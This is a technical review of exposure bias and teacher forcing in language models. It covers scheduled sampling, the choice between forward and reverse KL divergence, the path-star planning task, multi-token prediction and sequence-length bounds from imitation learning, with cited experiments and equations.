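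Part of the disagreement comes from the word "generalisation". A model may have to continue a training sentence, a sentence from a new book, or a sentence it has written itself. In the usual sense, a model generalises if it does about as well on the new book as on the training text, when both come from the same distribution. Exposure bias, as its critics describe it, is a further drop in performance between the new book and the model's own sentence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, proposed measuring exposure bias by the quality of the sentences a model completes. In reply, He and colleagues said that Xu and Zhang's comparison of training and test data measured the generalisation gap instead. Under Proposition 1, that comparison might be a reasonable measure of exposure bias.

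The regret from the previous section makes the connection exact. Write $\ell(s)$ for the model's KL loss after prefix $s$. The extra loss on the model's own prefixes is then

$$\mathcal{R} - T\varepsilon = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{s} \big(Q_F(s) - P(s)\big)\,\ell(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible prefixes at position $t$. The bracket is the mismatch, the difference between how often the model produces a prefix and how often it occurs in real text. The factor $\ell(s)$ is how badly the model predicts after that prefix. If the model predicted equally well after every prefix, the differences would cancel and the mismatch would do no harm. Likewise, uneven predictions would cause no extra loss if the model produced each prefix as often as people do.

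In the two-letter language, the model begins with b nine percentage points too often, and its loss after b is 1.76. The product of these, 0.158, accounts for all the extra loss. More training sequences that begin with b would probably reduce both factors, so better generalisation is a remedy here even though the harm arises through the mismatch between training and generation.

The cure is less certain for prefixes that real text almost never contains. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) studies a "student" model trained to imitate a "teacher". It proves an upper bound on the student's exposure bias, made up of a weighted average of the student's deviations on the teacher's prefixes plus a quadratic term. The proof assumes that no prefix is more than a fixed number of times as likely for the student as for the teacher, which is the same kind of coverage condition as the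 constant $C$ in imitation learning. Where this condition holds with a modest constant, doing well on familiar prefixes also limits the model's errors on its own prefixes. Otherwise, a model can have an excellent test loss and still fail on its own output.

The two accounts also predict different results from training on more text. If ordinary generalisation is the whole problem, errors after the model's own prefixes should fall at the same rate as the test loss. If the mismatch matters separately, they should fall more slowly, because the added text seldom contains the model's own mistakes. With unlimited data and a well-specified model, errors disappear after both human-written and model-generated prefixes, so only the rates at which they fall before that limit can distinguish the accounts.

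The early evidence is mixed. Tianxing He and colleagues report that a model with a perplexity of 84, trained to imitate one with a perplexity of 24, predicted only 1 or 2% worse after its own prefixes than after real ones. A model can evidently fit badly and still predict almost as well from its own output as from real text. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-2's log-perplexity was almost perfectly correlated with its per-step error (0.9997) but only weakly with its regret per token (0.40). However, they compared different text lengths within a single model, so the result doesn't show whether a model that generalised better would also accumulate fewer errors.

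The harm also appears to vary by domain under the same training procedure. According to *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), exposure bias may matter little for text but is not negligible for audio tokens. Quality dropped considerably when the model relied on its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones, especially with tokenisers that require several predictions at each time step, any of which can be wrong. This supports Schmidt insofar as teacher forcing alone doesn't determine the harm. But the comparison probably overstates exposure bias, because correct earlier tokens also give away information about the answer. The model in the earlier copying example likewise got far more tokens wrong on its own, although its predictions never became less reliable.

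Larger models should suffer less on either account, since they usually generalise better and make fewer initial mistakes. On the generalisation account, the problem would fade without any change to the training procedure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats compounding errors as a problem in addition to the limit on what any model can achieve in a single step. But its theory assumes that the distance between two prefixes never shrinks as they grow longer, which leaves little room for recovery. Without recovery, lower error rates may not be enough. If a larger model makes a tenth as many errors per token but people ask it for texts ten times as long, each text will contain as many initial errors as before, and those errors can affect ten times as much later text.

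## The view that likelihood is the wrong objective

Four years before Schmidt's paper, Ferenc Huszár's *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) offered a different explanation for implausible output. Huszár thought that maximising likelihood was the wrong objective for a model meant to produce realistic samples. He also proved that scheduled sampling, the remedy Bengio and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, trains models towards the wrong distribution.

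### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling changes the prefixes used in training and leaves the targets alone. For each training sequence, the program works through the positions in order:

1. The network predicts the next token from the current prefix. The loss is the negative log-probability of the real token at that position.
2. The program flips a weighted coin. With probability $r$ it adds the real token to the prefix, and otherwise it adds a token that the network picks, either by sampling or by taking the most probable one.
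3. The program moves to the next position and repeats.

With $r = 1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $r = 0$ the network sees only its own output. An untrained network's output is close to random, so $r$ starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues suggest a linear decline, an exponential one, or an "inverse sigmoid", which they used for captioning. For batch number $i$ and a constant $k$ it is

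$$r_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, for example, $r$ stays above 0.87 for the first 5,000 batches, falls to 0.5 at about batch 6,900 and is down to 0.04 by batch 10,000.

Scheduled sampling flips a separate coin for each token. A single flip for the whole sequence gave very poor results, probably because the network's errors piled up early in training. The method also loses the parallel training that teacher forcing allows, because each choice of token depends on the earlier ones, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out.

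Bengio and colleagues trained a captioning network on 75,000 photographs and tested it on 5,000 others, comparing its captions with five human ones per photograph. Higher scores are better:

| Training method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Real prefixes | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Real prefixes, with dropout | 28.1 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
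| The network's own tokens throughout | 11.2 | 49.7 |

They also used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning competition. The row with random words is a control that draws the replacement tokens from a uniform distribution instead of from the network. It achieved about a fifth of the BLEU-4 gain and half of the CIDEr gain, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on showing the network its own mistakes. But dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training, lowered both scores, so not every regulariser provides that benefit.

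### Why the true distribution is not the best answer

Huszár's proof needs only sequences of two symbols. Let $P_1$ be the real distribution of the first symbol and $P_2$ the real distribution of the second symbol when nobody knows the first. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, Q_1) + r\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid z) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid z)\big)\Big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_2 \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid z)\big)\Big]$$

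With $r = 1$, the first two terms are ordinary maximum likelihood. The last term applies when the program has replaced the first symbol. The replacement $z$ is unrelated to the real sequence, but the target is still that sequence's second symbol. Since the network isn't given the original first symbol, its best prediction is $P_2$ for every $z$.

Bengio and colleagues didn't pass gradients through the choice of replacement. Only the first term therefore trains the first symbol, and a flexible enough network learns it correctly. For the second symbol, the two remaining terms pull in different directions, and the optimum is a weighted average:

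$$Q(\cdot \mid z) = r\,P(\cdot \mid z) + (1-r)\,P_2$$

This equals the true distribution only if $r = 1$ or the second symbol doesn't depend on the first.

Suppose the data contain only AA and BB, half each, and $r = 0.5$. When the network's prefix is A, half the time the A is real and the target is A. The other half of the time the A is a replacement, and the target is equally likely to be A or B. The network therefore learns to repeat the first symbol with probability 0.75, and a quarter of its output is AB or BA, which never occur in the data. If the program replaces every first symbol, the repeat probability falls to 0.5 and half the output is AB or BA. More data or a larger network would not correct this. Even a network that started out perfect would change, because it gives B zero probability after A, so its loss would be infinite the first time a replaced A came with the target B.

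Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. The log loss used in maximum likelihood has this property, as Shao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). Scheduled sampling loses it because the model can be trained on a target that belongs to a different prefix, the same fault that produced "I took a walk walk" in the earlier example.

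### Does the network learn to ignore its prefix?

In the limit of $r = 0$, the optimal network predicts each symbol from its position alone. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling pushes networks in this direction, so that a recurrent network would use its state as a simple counter, regardless of what the prefix contains. Such a network recovers easily from mistakes because its predictions don't depend on earlier symbols. He speculates that the method may nonetheless have done so well at captioning because training stopped well before the optimum, at a point where the network happened to perform well.

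A result from Bengio and colleagues' speech experiments fits this reading. The task was to label each short slice of a recording, and neighbouring slices usually have the same label. A teacher-forced network got 15.0% of the labels wrong when given the real previous labels and 46.0% wrong when it had to use its own. A network trained only on its own labels had error rates of 34.6% and 35.8% in the same two conditions. Bengio and colleagues concluded that it "effectively ignores its own predictions" and relies on the sound. That works for speech, where the sound largely determines the label, but the same training method did very badly in captioning, where each word depends heavily on the words before it.

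Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the claim by measuring how much each predicted word depended on the source sentence and how much on the prefix. Teacher-forced networks relied less and less on the source as a translation grew longer, and this decline was smaller in networks fine-tuned with scheduled sampling. Korakakis and Vlachos take this as confirming Huszár's claim, but argue that relying less on the prefix is good in translation, because the source sentence is always correct and the generated prefix may not be.

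Korakakis and Vlachos's other measurements show that the networks did not ignore the prefix altogether. In German-to-English translation, scheduled sampling raised a transformer's BLEU score from 34.08 to 34.65 when the network generated from its own prefix. When they supplied the real prefix at every step, the teacher-forced network improved to 35.96, while the network trained with scheduled sampling fell to 29.84. A network that only counted its position would have scored the same with either prefix. Scheduled sampling had evidently made the network worse at using a correct prefix. Adding a penalty on changing the weights that matter most for real prefixes raised the score on the network's own prefixes further, to 35.19, so the benefit largely survives when the network retains some of its original training.

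Lamb and colleagues accepted that scheduled sampling may not converge to the right model, but replied that its gains still suggest "something indeed needs to be fixed", or replaced, in maximum-likelihood training. The captioning control weakens this reply a little, because random words produced part of the gain. But Huszár didn't dispute that something was wrong with models trained by maximum likelihood, only what it was.

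### What each direction of KL divergence favours

Huszár starts from the observation that people judge a generative model by looking at its samples. He assumes that a sample seems worse the more it surprises the judge, and he measures surprise as the sample's negative log-probability under the distribution the judge expects. He also assumes that this distribution matches the real distribution $P$. To get the best ratings, a model with distribution $Q$ should therefore minimise $-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log P(x)]$.

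The best strategy under that measure is to produce the single most probable sequence every time. To prevent this, Huszár adds a reward for the entropy of the model's output, which gives the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. On this account, the mismatch between training models on the forward divergence and judging them on the reverse one is the problem.

A variant of the two-symbol language shows how far the two divergences can differ. Real sequences are now AA 49.5% of the time and BB 49.5%, with AB and BA making up the remaining 1%. Suppose the model's choice of the second symbol can't depend on the first, so it can only set how often it writes A. The forward divergence is lowest when the model writes A half the time. The reverse divergence is lowest when it writes A either about 99% or about 1% of the time.

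| | AA | BB | AB or BA | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sequences | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Model that writes A half the time | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Model that writes A 99% of the time | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that covers both peaks, even though half its output comes from the valley between them. The rival model writes almost only AA. BB makes up nearly half the data, so the logarithm of the rival's very small probability for BB adds a large penalty. Reverse KL is lower for the rival because it averages over what the model writes. Nearly all of that is AA, which is common in the data, and BB hardly affects the average. A judge who saw one sample would also prefer the rival, but a judge who saw twenty would notice that they were all the same.

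The reverse KL penalty for missing a peak is limited. *CoDMD* (2026) proves that if two peaks don't overlap and a model reproduces one of them exactly, the divergence is $-\ln w$, where $w$ is the share of the data in that peak. With peaks of 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.36 for copying the larger and 1.20 for copying the smaller, so the model ends up copying the larger. In a summary of his paper, *How to Train your Generative Models?*, Huszár calls forward KL "liberal" and reverse KL "conservative".

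Neither direction of the divergence is biased in the way scheduled sampling is. The true distribution minimises both, and a model that could read its first symbol would reach zero on both in this example. The difference matters only when the model can't fit the data, or when there is too little data to determine the distribution. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) give a more precise version in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*: once a model is close to its target, the two divergences push its weights in almost the same direction. Behaviour cloning also does worst when the model can't fit the data, so both accounts imply problems for the same models.

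The usual contrast between forward and reverse KL has exceptions. In a small artificial task, Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL made a model's output less varied than its target, but more varied once the target became too hard to imitate. Models with many peaks can also behave differently from a model with one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that when a pretrained model learns a new task, forward KL draws probability away from its old abilities, while reverse KL tends to preserve them.

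Reverse KL is impractical as a training loss, so Huszár proposed a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones, can approximate these divergences.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

Huszár's account explains bad output in cases where the prefix mismatch can't. The model that writes A half the time begins its sequences with A as often as real ones do. The mismatch term from the previous section is therefore zero, yet half the model's output is implausible. Models without prefixes can also produce implausible output. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters by minimizing forward KL, and the curve put much of its probability where there was no data.

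There is evidence that large language models also make predictions that are too broad. Zucchet and Linderman prove that if a network with a softmax output is at an optimum of the forward divergence, the average entropy of its predictions exceeds the entropy of the data by exactly the remaining divergence. In the two-symbol example, the data have an entropy of 0.75 and the divergence is 0.64, so the model's entropy is 1.39. For real text, nobody knows the entropy of the data or the divergence, but their sum is the training loss. In OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, the entropy of the predictions closely matched the loss at every model size.

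Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models assign some probability to text outside the data distribution. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because it gives the amount of extra uncertainty but not which text receives the extra probability. Some of it could fall on good sentences that people rarely write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a model's ability to write valid new sentences to this same spread of probability. Larger models have a lower loss, so the extra uncertainty should shrink as models grow.

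Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, changed the objective while keeping the real prefixes, which is close to the experiment Huszár's account calls for. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a mixture of the usual loss and a rough approximation to the reverse one. In practice, the method multiplies the update for each real token by

$$\eta + (1-\eta)\,Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\eta$ sets the mixture. With $\eta = 0.1$, a token to which the model already gives probability 0.5 counts about five times as much as one to which it gives 0.01. The model thus learns less from surprising tokens, some of which are noise.

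On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of the largest model rose from 18.2 to 23.4, but human judges preferred its samples to those of the model trained by likelihood, by 135 judgements to 85, with 95 ties. They also preferred its samples on web pages, by 139 to 79, but not on stories, where the result was 111 to 119. A model with worse likelihood can therefore produce text that people prefer, even if it never trained on its own output.

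This supports Huszár's view that likelihood is a poor guide to sample quality, but it supports his preference for reverse KL less clearly. Favouring tokens that are already probable sharpens the distribution, and a decoding rule can do that without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues restricted sampling to the most probable tokens and tuned the cut-off, the ordinary model did about as well on automatic measures. The result doesn't rule out exposure bias either, because a model that writes fewer odd tokens also has fewer odd prefixes to continue, which may improve its later predictions.

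Zhang and colleagues tested both directions of KL on artificial languages, where they knew the true distribution. As Huszár expected, pure reverse KL gave less probability to impossible word pairs than forward KL did, about 24 times less in a language with 1,000 words and statistics taken from web text. But its overall distribution there was about four times as far from the true one, by a symmetric measure. A mixture of the two directions usually came closest to the true distribution.

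Huszár also hoped that the choice of objective would explain why adversarial training produced such realistic images, since its objective resembles reverse KL more than likelihood does. Later experiments count against this explanation. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, who introduced adversarial training, reports that adversarial networks trained to minimise forward KL still produce sharp images and leave out much of the variety in the data. They also leave out more than their limited capacity can account for. Goodfellow had once held the same theory as Huszár, but concluded that some other part of the training procedure was responsible.

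The assumption about human judges is also doubtful. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times, and it lands heads with a probability of 60%. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a surprise of 51 on Huszár's measure, compared with 67 for a typical sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. A judge who knew the coin's bias would still find 100 heads suspicious. Similarly, the most probable continuation of a text is often dull or repetitive. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that human-like text is fairly probable under a language model but not extremely so. Real text also includes spam and common misconceptions, which a careful reader would mark down however often they occur. Finally, the entropy term represents something no judge can see in a single sample.

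Too broad a distribution doesn't obviously explain repetition. Greedy decoding often traps language models in loops, and Zhang and colleagues still found loops after changing the objective. Nor does breadth explain why one bad token should lead to more. Huszár's argument would apply unchanged to a model that wrote implausible tokens at a constant rate, with none affecting the next. Yet he describes the same symptom as Bengio and colleagues, in which a model produces an unlikely prefix and then has trouble recovering. Lamb and colleagues' remedy trains a network to behave alike on real and generated prefixes. It gave no benefit in speech synthesis when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps but helped on longer ones, which is easier to understand if errors build up.

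Part of the difficulty is that switching to reverse KL changes both the source of the prefixes and the direction of the comparison at each step. Zucchet and Linderman varied these separately in a small language model that learned from larger ones. Changing the direction affected the entropy of the model's predictions two to three times as much as changing the source of the prefixes. But entropy measures variety, and a model can lose variety without making fewer mistakes.

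## The view that the damage is done during training

The argument that errors compound assumes that the model predicts well as long as its prefix comes from real data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing sometimes fails to produce such a model.

They separate two complaints that critics usually treat as one. The first is that even a model with a low error rate can go wrong when generating a long text. Such a model still predicts the right next token almost every time, so a program that checked its output and backtracked after mistakes could get good text out of it. The second complaint is that, on some tasks, teacher-forced training produces a model that predicts the next token badly even after a real prefix.

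### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated the training failure with a simple puzzle. A path-star graph consists of numbered points, called nodes, on branches that lead out from a centre. This one has five branches:

```
17 → 42 → 8  → 63 → 91
17 → 5  → 77 → 30 → 14
17 → 26 → 3  → 58 → 49
17 → 88 → 11 → 70 → 36
17 → 54 → 29 → 95 → 2
```

The prompt lists the 20 connections in random order (63→91, 17→5, 29→95 and so on), followed by the start (17) and the goal (49). The model has to write the path between them: 17, 26, 3, 58, 49. Every example has new numbers in a new order, so the model needs a general method.

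The easy method is to work backwards. The only connection into 49 comes from 58, and the only one into 58 comes from 3, which in turn comes from 26.

During training, though, the model predicts each node from the prompt and the real path so far. To predict the node after 26, it can find the one connection that leads out of 26 and copy the node at the other end. It can predict every later node the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

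The shortcut doesn't work for the first node after the centre, because five connections lead out of 17. To choose 26, the model must trace the path back from 49 internally before it writes anything. The later nodes in the answer could have helped it learn to do this, since they give the route. But once the model has learned to predict them with the shortcut, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change its weights.

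That leaves only the loss on the first node, which does not decrease with partial progress. A model that gets two of the three backward steps right still lands on the wrong node. If the network had ten operations to choose from at each step, it would have to search 1,000 combinations for three steps, and $10^{18}$ for the 18 steps that a path of 20 nodes requires. This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan mention that a network biased toward repeating the same operation at every step would be an exception, since it would have only ten options to try.

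A model that has learned only the shortcut gives each of the five neighbours of 17 a probability of 0.2 and then follows the chosen branch without error. Its chance of writing the whole path correctly is $0.2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.2$. If an evaluator supplied the correct prefix at every step, the same model would get 80% of the nodes right on average.

### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent design. All the test graphs were new but had the same shape as the training graphs. These are the percentages of correct paths on graphs with five branches and five nodes per path, counting the centre:

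| Training method | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Teacher forcing, path reversed | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Real prefix hidden | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

With two branches, models trained with ordinary teacher forcing scored 49 to 50%, again no better than guessing. They fitted their training graphs perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes in those graphs.

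Reversing the path makes the task easy because the model writes 49 first and can then look up one connection at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the real prefix by replacing the answer tokens in the input with a dummy symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as expected if it was working back from the goal. The other two models couldn't even fit the training data this way, and GPT-2 Large also scored zero on two-branch graphs with 20 nodes per path.

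Two further tests support the explanation. When the experimenters started the models on a randomly chosen branch of the five-branch graph, the models followed it to the end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. And when they trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, with no later nodes where it could use the shortcut, it still scored only 18.9%. So the first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the model would have got from learning the later nodes.

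### Why exposure to its own errors is not the cause

When the model chooses the first branch, its prefix contains only the prompt and the start node, which the prompt also names. The model has not made a mistake yet, and its input looks just like its training inputs, so exposure bias can't explain the wrong choice.

Errors barely accumulate after the first node, either. Given the correct first node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even when it was 40 nodes long. After a wrong first node, every later node differs from the reference path but correctly follows the node before it. The copying model in the earlier example behaved the same way.

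The other accounts also emphasise conditions that don't hold here. Transformers can represent the solution, so the model class isn't misspecified, and the correct model would have zero loss, so maximum likelihood has the right optimum. Schmidt's description fits better, because the models fail to generalise from their training graphs to new ones. But Schmidt wanted to show that teacher forcing wasn't to blame, whereas here hiding the real prefix raised GPT-2 Large's score from 19% to 99%.

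Bachmann and Nagarajan go further and say that no checking program could correct a model with this fault. That claim is too strong for their own task, because a program that detected a path ending at the wrong node could always succeed by trying the other four branches. But the program would then be doing the planning, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of choices. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths to try.

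### How general is the failure?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the result but traced part of the difficulty to how the puzzle presents the graph. When the prompt began with the question and listed each branch's connections in order, a teacher-forced transformer solved graphs with two to five branches in every run. This version is much easier, though, because the correct first node is always a fixed distance from the goal in the list.

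Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, is a stronger rebuttal because it keeps the connections shuffled. Small transformers still failed on the standard task, but several modest changes to the training data or the loss let them learn it. One change was to choose the goal from anywhere along the branch during training. Finding 26 takes one backward step if the goal is 3 and two if the goal is 58, so the model can learn the short cases first and extend the method. Training on graphs of different sizes also worked. In both cases the real prefix still revealed the later nodes, so the shortcut alone doesn't make the task unlearnable. In Frydenlund's view, the model needs easier versions of the same problem, which the original task happens not to provide.

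Replacing some of the real nodes in the prefix with random ones, a simplified form of scheduled sampling, also worked. Scheduled sampling was invented to reduce exposure bias, but exposure bias isn't the problem in this task, and the random nodes helped by making the shortcut unreliable. An improvement from altered prefixes is therefore weak evidence that exposure bias was hurting a model.

None of these changes worked well on larger graphs. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found in *The Depth Ceiling* that the limit depends mainly on how many steps a model must work out internally. They trained models to give only the first node, always at a single depth, and counted any result reliably better than guessing as a success. A small transformer managed three steps but not four. The shortest branches in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had four nodes after the centre, so the two results agree.

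Larger models did only slightly better. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven when given examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, although training directly on eight-step problems taught them nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore think the main obstacle is discovering the method, which fits Frydenlund's explanation. They contrast their result with earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graph problems handled at least 15 steps.

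The result also depends on where the model gets the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had the model memorise the connections of one large graph during training instead of supplying them in the prompt. Next-token training then succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy of up to 100% on paths the model had never seen. It succeeded even when the model was trained to find only the first node of the path, the setting in which GPT-2 Large had failed. In memorising the connections, the model had given nodes on the same branch similar internal representations, so it could match the goal to its branch in a single step. Nagarajan worked on both papers, and the later one limits the original claim to graphs that first appear in the prompt.

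### Predicting several tokens at once

Hiding the whole prefix is a drastic remedy. Multi-token prediction keeps the real prefix but asks the model for the next $k$ tokens instead of one, using a separate output layer, or head, for each:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \log Q_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_{<t})$$

The term with $m = 0$ is the usual loss. In the five-branch example, the second head has to predict 3 from only the prompt and 17. It can't look up what follows 26, because 26 isn't in its input yet.

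*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on path-star graphs with two branches. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples. The models still generated one token at a time, using only the first head.

Their explanation is simplest on paths of three nodes, where the second head's target is the goal, which is in the prompt. Learning to predict the goal trains the network's first layer to attend to it, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads there. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this backward method. They also tried graphs that branch at every node, where a real prefix doesn't give away the next step. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut is only part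 of its benefit.

Multi-token prediction does not reliably fix the problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with four extra heads failed on the larger five-branch graph, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. The benefit on other planning problems also varies widely. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven-token prediction on two puzzles. Accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, which asks for a sum that reaches a target number. For Blocksworld, a problem about rearranging blocks, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points from predicting a second token.

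Developers now commonly train large language models with multi-token prediction. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. Developers have another reason to use it, since the extra heads can draft tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up generation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tested multi-token prediction on a 14-billion-parameter model and found that it significantly improved benchmark scores but barely changed next-token loss on held-out text, while adding 7% to training time. We would expect this result if the extra head taught the model something that next-token loss barely measures, but the test doesn't show that it taught planning. Teoh also found that part of the standard multi-token training signal is noise that interferes with next-token learning, and that this interference is worse in larger models.

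The mismatch between training and generation can return if a model also generates several tokens at a time. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes errors that accumulate within a block of tokens because the model's own predictions replace the real prefix it had in training.

### From puzzles to ordinary text

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to real writing with tasks modelled on wordplay. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing "shoes" and "spies". In the simplest task, the model must write two "children" followed by the "parent" they share.

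The efficient approach is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the model would need to learn 5,000 links. But under teacher forcing, both children are already in the prefix when the model predicts the parent, so it never has to plan the parent in advance. Instead, it learns which of about 250,000 pairs of children go together. The model can still learn the task but needs far more data, which is a milder failure than guessing at random.

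Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding the hidden-prefix objective raised the score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks for Gemma, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. The gains were much smaller or absent in a transformer with 86 million parameters. On real news summaries, larger GPT-2 models trained this way produced slightly more varied text at the same quality on one dataset, but the difference wasn't always noticeable on another.

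There is little evidence from ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a teacher-forced model would write stories with arbitrary twists, because it learns to explain a twist from earlier events and not to plan those events with the twist in mind. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation. Frydenlund doubts that the failure matters much for complex tasks, because small changes were enough to make the path-star task learnable. Ordinary text also contains many short-range versions of the same problem, such as a sentence that sets up its own last word, and these may provide the easy cases that the path-star task lacks.

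The failure is most likely to matter when a model has to plan many steps ahead without writing any of them down. Xu and colleagues still used teacher forcing but trained models to write out the backward search before answering, and the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. This works because the training text contains the plan before the answer, whereas published novels rarely include the author's outline.

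## What learning theory says about sequence length

The quadratic bound from imitation learning starts from an average error per step and assumes that everything after the first mistake goes as badly as possible. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) started from the error on whole sequences and proved that, under certain conditions, the performance gap between an expert and a model trained on the expert's prefixes need not grow with sequence length. Other theorists have shown that the gap can still grow with length when no model in the class matches the expert, or when the outputs are continuous numbers rather than tokens.

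### Treating each sequence as one observation

Since teacher forcing is maximum likelihood on whole sequences, Foster and colleagues measure its error at that level, with the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no sequence in common. Rare sequences can't dominate it, as they can with KL divergence. If a model gives zero probability to sequences that make up 1% of real text, the forward KL divergence is infinite, but those sequences add only 0.01 to the squared Hellinger distance.

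Suppose the learner picks from a finite class $\Pi$ of models, one of which is the true distribution $P$, and trains on $n$ independent sequences. A standard argument limits how far from $P$ the chosen model can be:

1. Take any wrong model $Q$ in the class. If $x$ is a real sequence, the average value of $\sqrt{Q(x)/P(x)}$ is $1 - D_H^2/2$.
2. The average of the product of these ratios over $n$ sequences is $(1 - D_H^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$.
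3. Training can prefer $Q$ to $P$ only if $Q$ gives the training data at least as much probability, which makes the product at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$.
4. The class has $|\Pi|$ models, so the chance that training picks one at a squared distance of $D_H^2$ or more is at most $|\Pi|\,e^{-nD_H^2/2}$.

If we call that last quantity $\delta$ and solve for the distance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the trained model $\hat Q$ satisfies

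$$D_H^2(P, \hat Q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $T$ doesn't appear, because the argument treats each sequence as a single observation.

### From distance to lost score

Now let each whole sequence earn a score between 0 and $R$, and let $\Delta$ be the expert's average score minus the learner's. If a judge marks a whole proof right or wrong, $R$ is 1. If every correct step earns a point, $R$ is $T$. For a deterministic expert, which has one right action in each state, Foster and colleagues prove that

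$$\Delta \le 4R\,D_H^2(P, \hat Q) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The older analysis gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\Delta \lesssim \frac{R\,T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million models, 10,000 training sequences, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the new bound is 0.014 at every length. The older bound, ignoring its constant, is about $0.0017\,T$, so it exceeds 1 after around 600 steps and is uninformative for longer sequences.

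The proof compares two cases. In the first, we follow the expert's actions and ask the learner at every state what it would do. In the second, we follow the learner's actions and ask the expert. Until their first disagreement, the two choose the same actions and so pass through the same states. The probability that they disagree at least once is therefore the same in both cases.

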